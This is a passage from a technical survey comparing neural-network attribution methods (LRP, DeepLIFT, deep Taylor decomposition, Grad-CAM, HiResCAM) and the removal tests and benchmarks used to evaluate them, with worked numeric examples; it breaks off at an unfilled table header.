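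| Method | Attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Squared distance from the gradient | Squared error when zeroing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, −1 | 0 | 13 |
| LRP-0, and DeepLIFT from zero | 6, −1 | 9 | 1 |
| $\alpha_1\beta_0$ | 5, 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Gamma rule, $\gamma = 1$ | 5.45, −0.45 | 6.32 | 0.50 |

The gradient ranks first on one score and last, by a wide margin, on the other. It predicts drops of 3, −1 and 2, but the actual drops are 5, −1 and 5.

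Part of this reversal comes from a difference in units. If we divide the relevance attributions by the inputs before comparing them with the gradient, LRP-0 and DeepLIFT give $(3, -1)$ and their distance from the gradient falls to 0. The distances of $\alpha_1\beta_0$ and the gamma rule fall to 1.25 and 0.37. If we multiply the gradient by the input before the removal test, the gradient's error falls from 13 to 1.

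Matching the units removes only part of the reversal. Gradient times input still does better than the gamma rule when the gradient is the reference (0 against 0.37) and worse when removal is the reference (1 against 0.50).

The gamma rule's error is low here because $\gamma$ happens to be 1, so this example does not show that it is the better method. No attribution can get an error of 0, because the separate effects of zeroing $x_1$ and $x_2$ sum to 4 while the joint effect is 5. Among attributions that sum to the output, the lowest possible error is 0.5, which the Shapley value $(5.5, -0.5)$ achieves. Shrikumar and colleagues gave DeepLIFT a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately to approximate Shapley values better than Rescale does.

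### A reference point for every neuron

Zero is not a neutral reference either. DeepLIFT users choose a reference explicitly, but LRP does not require one. Montavon and colleagues offer a way to locate LRP's references.

Their starting point is Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its slopes there. Suppose $\tilde x$ is a root point, meaning an input near $x$ where the output is zero. Then

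$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f(\tilde x)}{\partial x_i} (x_i - \tilde x_i),$$

and each term can serve as the relevance of a feature. In an image, a good root point would be the same picture with only the recognised object blurred out. For a large network, searching for such a point is slow and may fail. Montavon and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to one neuron at a time, treating the neuron's relevance as a function of the activations just below it. They call this deep Taylor decomposition.

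Finding a root for one ReLU neuron is easy. Start at the current activations $a$ and move along some direction $v$ until $z$ reaches zero. This happens at

$$\tilde a = a - \frac{z}{w \cdot v}\, v,$$

and the share of input $i$ in the neuron's relevance $R$ is

$$\frac{w_i v_i}{w \cdot v}\, R.$$

Different directions lead to different LRP rules. The table shows the rules worked out for the example, where $w = (3, -1)$, including the $w^2$ rule, which uses the direction to the nearest root. The last column shows the removal test again, but with features reset to their values at the root instead of to zero.

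| Rule | Direction $v$ | Root point | Attributions | Squared error when resetting to the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 6, −1 | 1 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | (4, 1) | (2/11, 6/11) | 5.45, −0.45 | 0.21 |
| $\alpha_1\beta_0$ | (2, 0) | (1/3, 1) | 5, 0 | 0 |
| $w^2$ | (3, −1) | (1/2, 3/2) | 4.5, 0.5 | 0 |

All four rows use the same slopes, 3 and −1, but multiply them by the change from a different root to the input. This is why the $w^2$ rule gives $x_2$ a positive score of 0.5 even though $x_2$ lowers the output. The value of $x_2$ falls from 1.5 at the root to 1 at the input, and with a slope of −1, that decrease raises the output by 0.5.

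The 0 that $\alpha_1\beta_0$ gives to $x_2$ also looks more reasonable given the rule's root, which leaves $x_2$ at 1. Since $x_2$ has not changed, it should receive no relevance. When the removal test uses this root, the error falls from 1 to 0. A test that replaces features with zeros can therefore penalise a method for using a different reference, as can a comparison with the gradient.

This repair works only for a single neuron. In a deep network every neuron has its own root, and $x_1$ might be 1/3 at one neuron's root and 0 at another's. A tester therefore has no single baseline input to reset the features to.

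### How far the deep Taylor reading holds

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019) presents deep Taylor decomposition as the theoretical justification for LRP's propagation procedure. There are good reasons to doubt that this justification holds for whole networks. If it did, it might provide the correct answer that the gradient does not.

One comes from Montavon and colleagues, who assess the correctness of heatmaps by whether they are "consistent", meaning that the relevances sum to the output and none is negative. As with completeness, a heatmap can pass this check by giving the whole output to one pixel, which they acknowledge. Their experiments on pairs of handwritten digits confirmed that deep Taylor heatmaps are consistent and that squared gradients do not add up to the output. The deep Taylor rules guarantee that consistency, so confirming it is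 as circular as the gradient's perfect score under tiny noise.

A ReLU network consists of linear regions, connected sets of inputs on which the gradient is constant. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) shows that the first-order Taylor formula is exact only if the root lies in the same region as the input. Outside that region the gradient can be quite different, and the error has no bound. It also proves that when the formula is applied layer by layer, the root for a layer must still lie within the linear region of the rest of the network.

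The LRP rules do not ensure that the roots stay within the linear region. Montavon and colleagues derived the rules for a network with one hidden layer, then extended them to deeper networks by assuming that each neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant. Such a constant can exist locally, but only if the roots stay within the linear region, so the assumption cannot be used to show that they do. Montavon and colleagues also required biases to be zero or negative so that the all-zero input would be a root. Sixt and Landgraf give a counterexample in which a layer's biases are all −1. The layer's output at zero is 0, but its gradient there is also 0, so zero lies in a different region from any input with a positive output.

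Sixt and Landgraf then computed the roots explicitly in a small network with three layers of ten units, random weights and nonpositive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they checked whether the gradient at each root matched the gradient at the input, which it must if the two share a region. None of the four rules passed this check for every input. With $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, and 13.85% gave the same network output as the input, so they could not account for any of that output. The network was untrained, so the percentages are weak evidence about networks in use, but Sixt and Landgraf needed only one counterexample. They expect deeper networks to do worse because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

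Their theoretical results concern what happens when the roots do stay in the right region. If each root is locally constant, meaning that it does not move when the layer's input moves slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\, (x_i - \tilde x_i),$$

plus any relevance left over at the root. With a root at zero and nothing left over, this is gradient times input. That is awkward for a theory that Montavon and colleagues developed partly to escape the defects of the gradient.

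If the roots do move with the input, the theory permits too much. Consider one hidden value $h$ with reference $\tilde h$, and suppose its relevance is $h - \tilde h$. To continue to the layer below, deep Taylor decomposition needs the derivative of this relevance with respect to $h$, which is

$$1 - \frac{d\tilde h}{dh}.$$

This value is 1 when the reference is fixed, 1/2 when it moves half as fast as $h$, and −2 when it moves three times as fast. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one can justify any explanation by choosing how the reference moves.

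Each LRP rule is a fixed formula, so LRP itself cannot produce arbitrary explanations. However, the theory does not determine which rule is right. Sixt and Landgraf report that the 2019 overview advises users to inspect the properties of the network's layers and to ask people which kind of explanation they find most understandable. This is sensible advice for producing a readable heatmap, but it gives a tester no correct answer to score against. Deep Taylor decomposition convincingly explains what the rules do at a single neuron, but it is much weaker at explaining what the final numbers mean in a deep network.

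### LRP and DeepLIFT as modified gradients

The argument against using the gradient as a reference has so far been that LRP and DeepLIFT compute something else. Ancona and colleagues raise a serious difficulty for this argument. They prove that both methods are backpropagation with one change, and that the change has no effect in an important case.

Their Proposition 1 concerns the epsilon rule with negligible $\varepsilon$. Suppose the relevance of each unit in some layer is its activation times a coefficient, $R_j = \rho(z_j)\, c_j$. This holds at the output, where the coefficient is 1 for the target. Putting it into the rule gives

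$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, \rho(z_j)\, c_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{\rho(z_j)}{z_j}\, c_j.$$

The relevance of each lower unit is again its activation times a coefficient, so the same step applies at every layer down to the input. Backpropagation uses the same sum to compute derivatives, with the slope $\rho'(z_j)$ in place of the ratio $\rho(z_j)/z_j$.

Proposition 2 gives the same result for DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. Here the multiplier $m$ replaces the slope, and the last step multiplies by $x_i - \bar x_i$, the feature's difference from the baseline.

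Proposition 3 follows quickly. For a ReLU, $\rho(z)/z$ equals the slope, which is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The epsilon rule is therefore gradient times input on a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline matches the epsilon rule on any network that has no biases and whose nonlinearities satisfy $\rho(0) = 0$, because every unit is then at 0 in the baseline run. On a ReLU network without biases, all three methods therefore give the same result.

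This matters in practice because ReLU networks are common. A mismatch between the epsilon rule and gradient times input on such a network does indicate an error. Someone who rejects the gradient as an explanation because it misses the effect of a feature in a flat region also has to reject the epsilon rule on these networks.

A match with gradient times input confirms only that the calculation is correct, as does the gradient's own perfect score. On a network with biases, the attributions may still divide the output badly among the features. For example, for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 11$, LRP's epsilon rule matches gradient times input exactly but attributes 11 to $x$, although the output is 1.

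### Where the equivalence ends

The propositions cover only the epsilon rule and the Rescale rule. The $\alpha_1\beta_0$ and gamma rules treat positive and negative weights differently, and in the example they disagreed with the gradient even after the conversion of units. Montavon and colleagues used $\alpha_1\beta_0$ for every layer except the first in large image networks, and Sixt and Landgraf describe a later recipe that uses it in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected ones. So even when all of a network's activations are ReLUs, the LRP attributions people compute for it may not be gradient times input. Using $\alpha_1\beta_0$ throughout also has a serious fault, since the heatmaps can lose almost all information from the later layers.

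DeepLIFT differs from the gradient when a ReLU network has biases or the baseline is not zero. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 11$ with a baseline of 0, DeepLIFT's attribution is 1, or 1/11 per unit of input, while the gradient is 1. Small-noise infidelity would count this difference as an error, even though 1/11 is exactly the average rate at which the output rises between the baseline and the input.

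The nonlinearity also matters. For the hyperbolic tangent, $\rho(z)/z$ is the average slope between 0 and $z$, which can be far from the slope at $z$. At $z = 2$, the average slope is 0.48 and the slope at that point is 0.07. The epsilon rule's result is still meaningful, but comparing it with the gradient would be misleading.

The epsilon rule breaks down with the sigmoid function, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, because it divides the function's output by $z$. The output is 0.5 at $z = 0$, so the ratio becomes very large when $z$ is small. It is about 50 at $z = 0.01$ and about −50 at $z = -0.01$, while the slope is about 0.25 at both points. Ancona and colleagues found that the resulting attributions are concentrated on a few features, and they suspect this ratio is the cause. A low score against the gradient would be justified here, but the better argument against the attributions is that a tiny change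 in $z$ can flip their sign.

Networks that multiply activations together fall outside the propositions altogether. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process sequences, have gates that multiply one signal by another. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem for DeepLIFT with

$$h(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

At $(2, 1)$, both factors and the output are 1. With a zero baseline, the Rescale multipliers are 1/2 for the first ReLU and 1 for the second. If the product is propagated through its ordinary derivative, as in Ancona and colleagues' formulation, each feature gets an attribution of 1. The attributions sum to 2, but the output rose by 1, so DeepLIFT violates completeness, which it was designed to satisfy. Other researchers have adapted LRP to LSTMs by adding a special rule for products, but the result is no longer backpropagation with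 a modified slope.

### Different networks for the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues raise another objection to LRP and DeepLIFT, arguing that they lack implementation invariance. An attribution method has this property if it always gives equal attributions for functionally equivalent networks. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for every input, even if they differ internally. The gradient is implementation invariant because a derivative depends only on the function, and Integrated Gradients inherits the property from the gradient.

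The running example shows how this can happen. Since $3x_1 - x_2 = 3(x_1 + x_2) - 4x_2$, a second network can compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_2$ in hidden units and then combine them with weights 3 and −4. Each hidden value needs two ReLUs, one for positive values and one for negative, so that the two networks agree on all inputs. At $(2, 1)$ the ReLUs for negative values output 0, the hidden values are 3 and 1, the weighted terms are 9 and −4, and the output is again 5.

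The $\alpha_1\beta_0$ rule leaves out the −4 and gives the whole 5 to the unit that computes $x_1 + x_2$. That unit's sum is $2 + 1$, so two thirds of its relevance goes to $x_1$ and one third to $x_2$.

| Rule | One-unit network | Rewritten network |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6, −1 | 6, −1 |
| $\alpha_1\beta_0$ | 5, 0 | 3.33, 1.67 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 5.45, −0.45 | 4.29, 0.71 |

Under the gamma rule, $x_2$ changes from evidence against the class to evidence for it, although the function is the same. The LRP-0 attributions do not change. By Proposition 3, LRP-0 equals gradient times input on any ReLU network, with or without biases, so it is implementation invariant on these networks. LRP therefore violates the axiom only with some rules and some nonlinearities.

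DeepLIFT needs a bias to show the effect. These two expressions are equal for all inputs:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_1 - 2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

At $(6, 1)$ both networks output 3. In the left-hand network, the ReLU's input rises from −2 at the zero baseline to 3, while its output rises from 0 to 3. Its multiplier is therefore 3/5, and the attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 3.6 and −0.6, which sum to 3. In the right-hand network, the bias is added inside an inner ReLU, before $x_2$ enters. The inner ReLU's multiplier is 4/6 and the outer one's is 1, so the attributions are 4 and −1, which also sum to 3.

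Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the chain rule not holding for ratios of finite differences. But their example formula has only one intermediate value, so the intermediate differences cancel and the rule holds. The problem arises when a unit combines several inputs, as the outer ReLU does on the left-hand side, because the split between $x_1$ and $x_2$ then depends on where in the network the clipping happens.

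Whether this is a defect depends on what the attribution is meant to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution assigns blame for an output to the input features, regardless of how the network is implemented. They add that training from a different random start can produce different weights for the same function, and that it would be undesirable for the explanation to change as a result. This is persuasive if the explanation is for a loan applicant, who is affected only by the function. But an engineer tracing how a particular network computes its score may reasonably expect different answers for networks that compute it differently.

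But then the engineer cannot use infidelity or Sensitivity-n to check those answers. Both scores depend only on the function's outputs, so they compare $(5, 0)$ and $(3.33, 1.67)$ against the same reference, even if each correctly describes the network it came from. To check a claim about the path through a network, the engineer has to intervene on the hidden units along it.

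## Why pixel-level scores do not fit Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains an image classifier by assigning a value to each location in one of its hidden layers, then stretching the resulting map over the image. The heatmap's pixel values therefore come from values computed at the hidden layer. Testers can still compute pixel-level scores for the heatmap, but those scores partly measure the stretching.

### From feature maps to a heatmap

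A convolutional network turns an image into small grids called feature maps. Each map comes from one learned filter and shows how strongly that filter's pattern appears at each location. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) usually uses the last convolutional layer, because its units respond to meaningful things such as object parts and its maps still show where those things are.

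Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of map $k$ at location $(i, j)$, and let $Z$ be the number of locations in a map. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation, then averages the gradients within each map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It uses these averages as weights, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

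$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Software then enlarges $L$ to the size of the image by interpolation and usually rescales it to run from 0 to 1.

Every step loses information. Averaging removes the differences between the gradients at different locations, which turns out to be the most serious loss.

The ReLU in Grad-CAM removes evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only positive influences, and without the ReLU their error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. That is a good reason to keep it for locating objects, but an explanation of a class score should also include the evidence that lowered it. They offer a second map for this, made by flipping the sign of the gradients.

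Rescaling removes the units. If every value in the map were 100 times larger, the picture would look the same.

Enlarging a Grad-CAM map to the size of the image adds pixels but no detail. A 7×7 map has 49 values, while a 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, so each value covers a block of 32×32 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues used a finer 14×14 map and still suspected that low resolution was why their method missed the thin frames of bicycles.

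### Why there is no value per pixel

By the chain rule, the derivative of the score with respect to a pixel $x_p$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, \frac{\partial A^k_{ij}}{\partial x_p}.$$

A pixel's gradient combines how the class score changes with the feature maps and how the feature maps change with the pixel. Grad-CAM averages the first, multiplies it by the activation, and never computes the second. A Grad-CAM value therefore equals a pixel derivative only by coincidence. Small-noise infidelity measures distance from the pixel gradient, so it cannot show whether a Grad-CAM map is right. Selvaraju and colleagues invite confusion by describing the highlighted regions as pixels whose intensity should be increased to raise the score, which the formula does not support.

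The values in the enlarged map cannot be read as each pixel's share of the output either. Before rescaling, $\alpha_k A^k_{ij}$ is in units of output, so it is more like a contribution than a slope. But interpolation copies each value to about 1,024 pixels, which increases the total by the same factor. Dividing by 1,024 would restore the total, but this assumes that the pixels in a block contributed about equally. A unit in a late layer usually responds unevenly to a patch of the image much larger than the block beneath it.

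The mismatch can also improve Grad-CAM's score. In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) multiplied photographs by their heatmaps. The class score fell by 15% on average with Grad-CAM and by 97% with Integrated Gradients, perhaps partly because Grad-CAM's smooth maps leave the picture recognisable.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) has the same problem with axioms. It notes that one of its four axioms is ill-posed for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM with a more elaborate weighting, because the axiom concerns individual input features and the method returns a map over a hidden layer. It still lists Grad-CAM++ as not generally satisfying any of the four, though "not applicable" would be more accurate for the ill-posed one.

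### What averaging does to the map

Even at the feature-map layer, Grad-CAM can be wrong about which locations mattered. The table gives an example with a single map and two locations. It compares Grad-CAM's value at each location with the drop in output when that location's activation is set to zero.

| Output | Activations | Gradients | Grad-CAM before the ReLU | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
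| $A_1 - A_2$ | 2, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| $A_1$ | 2, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| $3A_1 - A_2$ | 1, 2 | 3, −1 | 1, 2 | 3, −2 |

In the first row, the gradients average to 0, so the Grad-CAM map is blank, although the first location produces the whole output of 2. In the second row, Grad-CAM gives both locations equal scores, although the output depends on only one of them. In the third row, Grad-CAM gives the highest score to the location that lowers the class score.

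Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found the second kind of error in a trained network. They built the network so that it could not use the lower part of the image, but that part still got positive scores. This violates Sensitivity(b), which requires that irrelevant features get a score of zero. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) attributes such violations to gradients that vary from place to place, which it describes as common in deeper layers.

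Grad-CAM's weights correctly measure how the output responds to a uniform change across a whole map. If every activation in map $k$ rises by the same small amount, the output changes at a rate of $Z\alpha_k$. In the first row, raising both activations equally leaves $A_1 - A_2$ unchanged, so a weight of 0 is correct. The mistake is to multiply this map-wide weight by one location's activation and treat the product as that location's contribution.

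One could therefore read a Grad-CAM heatmap more modestly, as showing where patterns that favour the class on average appear in the image. This reading is defensible but uncommon. Selvaraju and colleagues themselves describe the map as showing where the model has to look to make its decision.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, remove the averaging step. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

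$$H_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

For the three rows of the table, this gives (2, 0), (2, 0) and (3, −2), which match the drops in output exactly.

They match because the outputs are linear in the activations. The same holds for any network whose last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer. The score $f$ is a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias $b$, and each gradient is a weight. $H_{ij}$ is the part of the sum that comes from location $(i, j)$, and the parts add up to $f - b$.

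Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset, using two networks of this type. The average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the locations the network used ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the network and the object class. For HiResCAM the distance was always 0 by definition, because they define the locations used by the same product that HiResCAM computes. But setting a location to zero in such a network changes the score by exactly that product, so their definition has independent support, unlike the gradient's perfect infidelity under tiny noise.

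The difference can mislead people. Draelos and Carin show chest scans where Grad-CAM marks the heart and body wall as the regions a network used to detect lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM marks the lungs.

Yet Grad-CAM did slightly better when they scored the maps by overlap with the object in the photograph (31.8% against 29.1% on one network, and 29.4% against 28.9% on the other). For most classes, people who saw the heatmaps side by side also judged Grad-CAM's to be more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin warn against using overlap to judge correctness, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a correct explanation should then highlight the tracks.

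### When averaging does no harm

Many image networks end with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean, followed by a single linear layer. Their score is

$$f = \sum_k w_k \Big(\frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\Big) + b.$$

The gradient is $w_k / Z$ at every location in map $k$, so averaging it over locations does not change it. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore both give $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$, which is the location's exact contribution to the score. These contributions add up to the score minus the constant $b$. Class activation mapping (CAM), the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, gives the same map multiplied by $Z$, and rescaling the map for display removes this difference.

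This makes the averaging objection less important in practice. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks with this structure, and they had to modify a ResNet and a DenseNet to make Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ. The objection applies to VGG, which ends in several fully connected layers and which Selvaraju and colleagues used in many of their experiments. But HiResCAM has no guarantee for VGG either, because the layers above the feature maps are not linear.

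### A fair test at the feature-map layer

A fair test of Grad-CAM would treat the chosen layer as the input and use the map from before the ReLU, rescaling and enlargement. The tester sets all the activations at one location to zero, runs only the layers above, and compares the drop in the score with the map's value at that location. Doing the same for groups of locations gives Sensitivity-n at the feature-map layer. In the table's examples, Grad-CAM's squared errors for single locations sum to 4, 2 and 20.

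As with completeness for pixels, a correct total is not enough. Grad-CAM's values in the second row, (1, 1), sum to 2, which is the whole output.

HiResCAM can fail the test too. If the layers above compute $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A_1)$, which is flat above $A_1 = 1$, and $A_1$ is 2, HiResCAM gives 0, just as gradient times input does. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* proposes a version of Integrated Gradients for feature maps that starts from a background value, commonly zero. This also makes the baseline explicit, unlike Grad-CAM's formula.

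The choice of baseline also matters here. Setting every map to zero at one location may produce a combination of activations that the upper layers never received in training, so we may learn little about the original prediction from their response.

### Which layer the explanation is about

Passing this test would show that a map is right about the layers above it. It would not show which pixels produced the activations. Suppose a network has two pixels, both equal to 1, and computes

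$$A_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 2, \quad A_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) = 1, \quad f = A_1.$$

HiResCAM gives (2, 0) at the hidden layer. Draelos and Carin point out that HiResCAM applied to the pixels is the same as gradient times input, which here gives (1, 1). Both lists sum to 2, and each is correct for its own layer. But stretching the hidden map over the image would place all the heat on the first pixel, even though the second contributed just as much.

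This kind of mixing is a bigger concern in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and let the tokens exchange information through attention. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to such models. They identified six places in each transformer block where one could take the "feature maps", including the attention weights and the tokens before or after various steps. Each choice changes the meaning of the heatmap, and most of the papers did not fully describe their choice.

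Grad-CAM would be blank if it used the patch tokens in a standard vision transformer's final output. The model classifies from a separate class token, so those patch tokens have no effect on the score and their gradients are zero. A common solution is to use the normalised tokens that enter the last block. Attention in earlier blocks has already mixed information between these tokens. Wall and colleagues state that such tokens do not yet reflect relationships between patches, but this is true only in the first block.

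*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested Grad-CAM and 12 other methods on eight networks, using 1,000 photographs. One score is the share of images in which the hottest pixel falls inside a box around the object. A random pixel falls inside the box 61% of the time. Another score is the share of total heat that falls within the object's outline, which is 18% for a random map.

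| Network | Hottest pixel in the box | Heat within the outline |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 98% | 58% |
| ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | 93% | 56% |
| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 100% | 51% |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 55% | 27% |

ResNet-50 ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, so Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients cannot be why 42% of the heat falls outside the object. We cannot tell from the score whether the network used the background or the coarse grid blurred the object's edges.

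EfficientViT-B2 uses a form of attention that takes less compute and lets every location use information from the whole image. Nishankar and colleagues found that its final activations varied much less across locations than Swin's, and they attribute the misplaced heat to this. The networks also differ in size, so architecture may not be the only cause. If they are right, a hot corner could still correctly show where the evidence was in the feature map, after attention had moved it away from the object. Setting the activations in that corner to zero and rerunning the layers above would show whether the class score depended on them.

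## Experiments that remove features and measure the output

A removal test replaces some of the input features, runs the network again and checks whether the output changed as the attribution implied. It requires no gradients or access to the network's internals, and it can score any method that returns one number per feature. Removal tests are therefore the usual way to compare LRP, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM with gradient methods.

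Removal tests can be applied to all these methods, but they still favor some over others. Removing a feature is a large change, so these tests rely on the global reading of an attribution, and the plain gradient loses the advantage it had in tests with tiny noise. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) ranked 15 methods on six image tasks, mostly with removal tests. Maps of the gradient's absolute value had average ranks between 10.6 and 13.2.

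### Values and rankings

Some removal tests, such as Sensitivity-n and infidelity, compare the sum of the removed features' attributions with the drop in output.

Other tests use only the ranking. The tester removes the highest-ranked feature, then the two highest, and so on, and plots the output at each step. If the ranking is good, this most-relevant-first deletion curve falls quickly and the area under it is small. If the lowest-ranked features are removed first, the least-relevant-first curve should stay high for as long as possible. Squaring positive attributions changes neither curve, because it preserves their order.

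Testers also use insertion curves, which start with every feature replaced and restore the most relevant ones first. Restoring the top ten features gives the same input as removing all the others, so an insertion curve is the least-relevant-first removal curve read backwards, provided both use the same replacement values.

An attribution can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Take

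$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$$

at $(1, 1, 1)$, where the output is 1.4, and remove features by setting them to zero. Removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the maximum. Removing $x_3$ lowers the output by 0.4. The attribution $(0, 0, 0.4)$ therefore satisfies Sensitivity-1 exactly, whereas the Shapley value $(0.5, 0.5, 0.4)$ does not. But the Shapley value gives the better deletion curve:

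| Features removed | Output, removing $x_3$, $x_1$, $x_2$ | Output, removing $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Ancona and colleagues found a similar crossover in a network trained on handwritten digits. For a picture of a zero, Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty middle of the digit, and occlusion, which removes one pixel at a time, did not. They then ranked the pixels by each method's attributions and set them to zero, starting with the highest. Removing pixels in occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the Integrated Gradients order had the larger effect. They concluded that occlusion better explains each pixel in isolation and that Integrated Gradients better captures the effect of many pixels together.

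Such conflicts can occur despite a theorem by Guo and colleagues, under which an attribution that is optimal on four value tests is also optimal on six ranking tests. The theorem assumes that a single attribution gives the best possible match for every collection of removed sets, and no attribution does so in the example above. Removing $x_3$ alone matters more than removing $x_2$ alone, so $x_3$ needs the higher attribution. But removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together matters more than removing $x_1$ and $x_3$, so $x_2$ needs the higher one. The theorem therefore does not apply to this function, nor to most networks in which features can substitute for one another.

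### The Sensitivity-n experiments

Ancona and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of LRP and DeepLIFT with gradient methods on a value test. They compared gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP with the epsilon rule, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, and occlusion. For each number of removed features $n$, they sampled a hundred random sets and computed the Pearson correlation between the summed attributions and the output drops. They varied $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features and averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs per dataset.

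The networks ranged from very simple to fairly large:

- For MNIST digits, they used a fully connected network and a convolutional one, with four kinds of nonlinearity: ReLU, hyperbolic tangent, sigmoid and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU).
- For photographs, they used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and the much larger Inception V3 on ImageNet.
- For film reviews from the IMDB dataset, they used a shallow fully connected network and an LSTM.

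On the shallow review network, all the methods gave equivalent results and reached the maximum correlation for almost every $n$. Each word contributed to the output almost independently of the others, so the network behaved like a linear model. On the other networks, occlusion's correlation was perfect for single features, by definition, and fell steadily as more features were removed together.

DeepLIFT stayed close to Integrated Gradients on most networks, which is useful because DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. The exception was the LSTM, whose gates break DeepLIFT's completeness. Ancona and colleagues advise against using this version of DeepLIFT on LSTMs.

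LRP's epsilon rule matched gradient times input on the ReLU networks, where the two are mathematically equivalent. With sigmoid and softplus units, it did not produce meaningful attributions. Both functions are nonzero at $z = 0$, so the ratio $\rho(z)/z$ that LRP uses in place of the slope becomes very large near zero. This is a real fault in those attributions, and the test detected it without using the gradient as a reference.

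The ReLU results are not separate evidence for LRP, because identical attributions must get identical scores. The experiments also provide no evidence about the gamma or $\alpha_1\beta_0$ rules, DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule or Grad-CAM, because Ancona and colleagues did not include them.

Adding a constant $c$ to every attribution also leaves the correlation unchanged when all the sets have the same size $n$, because each sum rises by $nc$. Suppose the true contributions in a linear model are 3, 2 and −1. The attribution $(4, 3, 0)$ gets a perfect correlation for every set size at which the sums vary, although it adds up to 7 instead of 4 and gives zero to the third feature, which lowered the output.

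Ancona and colleagues go slightly too far when they infer from correlations near 1 that the methods correctly report negative evidence. Their deletion curves support the claim better, since removing the lowest-ranked pixels of the digit raised the output. On Inception V3, however, all the gradient-based methods predicted the sign of a contribution poorly.

### Two large benchmarks that disagree about LRP

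Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger comparison in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, applying 17 attribution methods to images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. They used three datasets and three networks for each type of data and scored the results with 20 metrics. Eleven of these metrics concern faithfulness, and most of those are removal tests.

On images, Grad-CAM's faithfulness was average and LRP's was low. LRP ranked between 11th and 16th on ten of the eleven metrics. It ranked first on the other, sufficiency, which measures whether inputs with similar explanations get the same prediction and does not involve removing features. Klein and colleagues suggest that LRP concentrates relevance on very few pixels and so leaves out others that matter.

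Guo and colleagues followed this design closely. They used the same three image networks and two of the three image datasets, ImageNet and OCT (a set of retinal scans). Nearly all of their ten metrics also appear in the larger benchmark. Yet LRP did well on both convolutional networks. The table gives average ranks among 15 methods, where 1 is best.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | EfficientNet, ImageNet | DeiT, ImageNet | ResNet-50, OCT | EfficientNet, OCT | DeiT, OCT |
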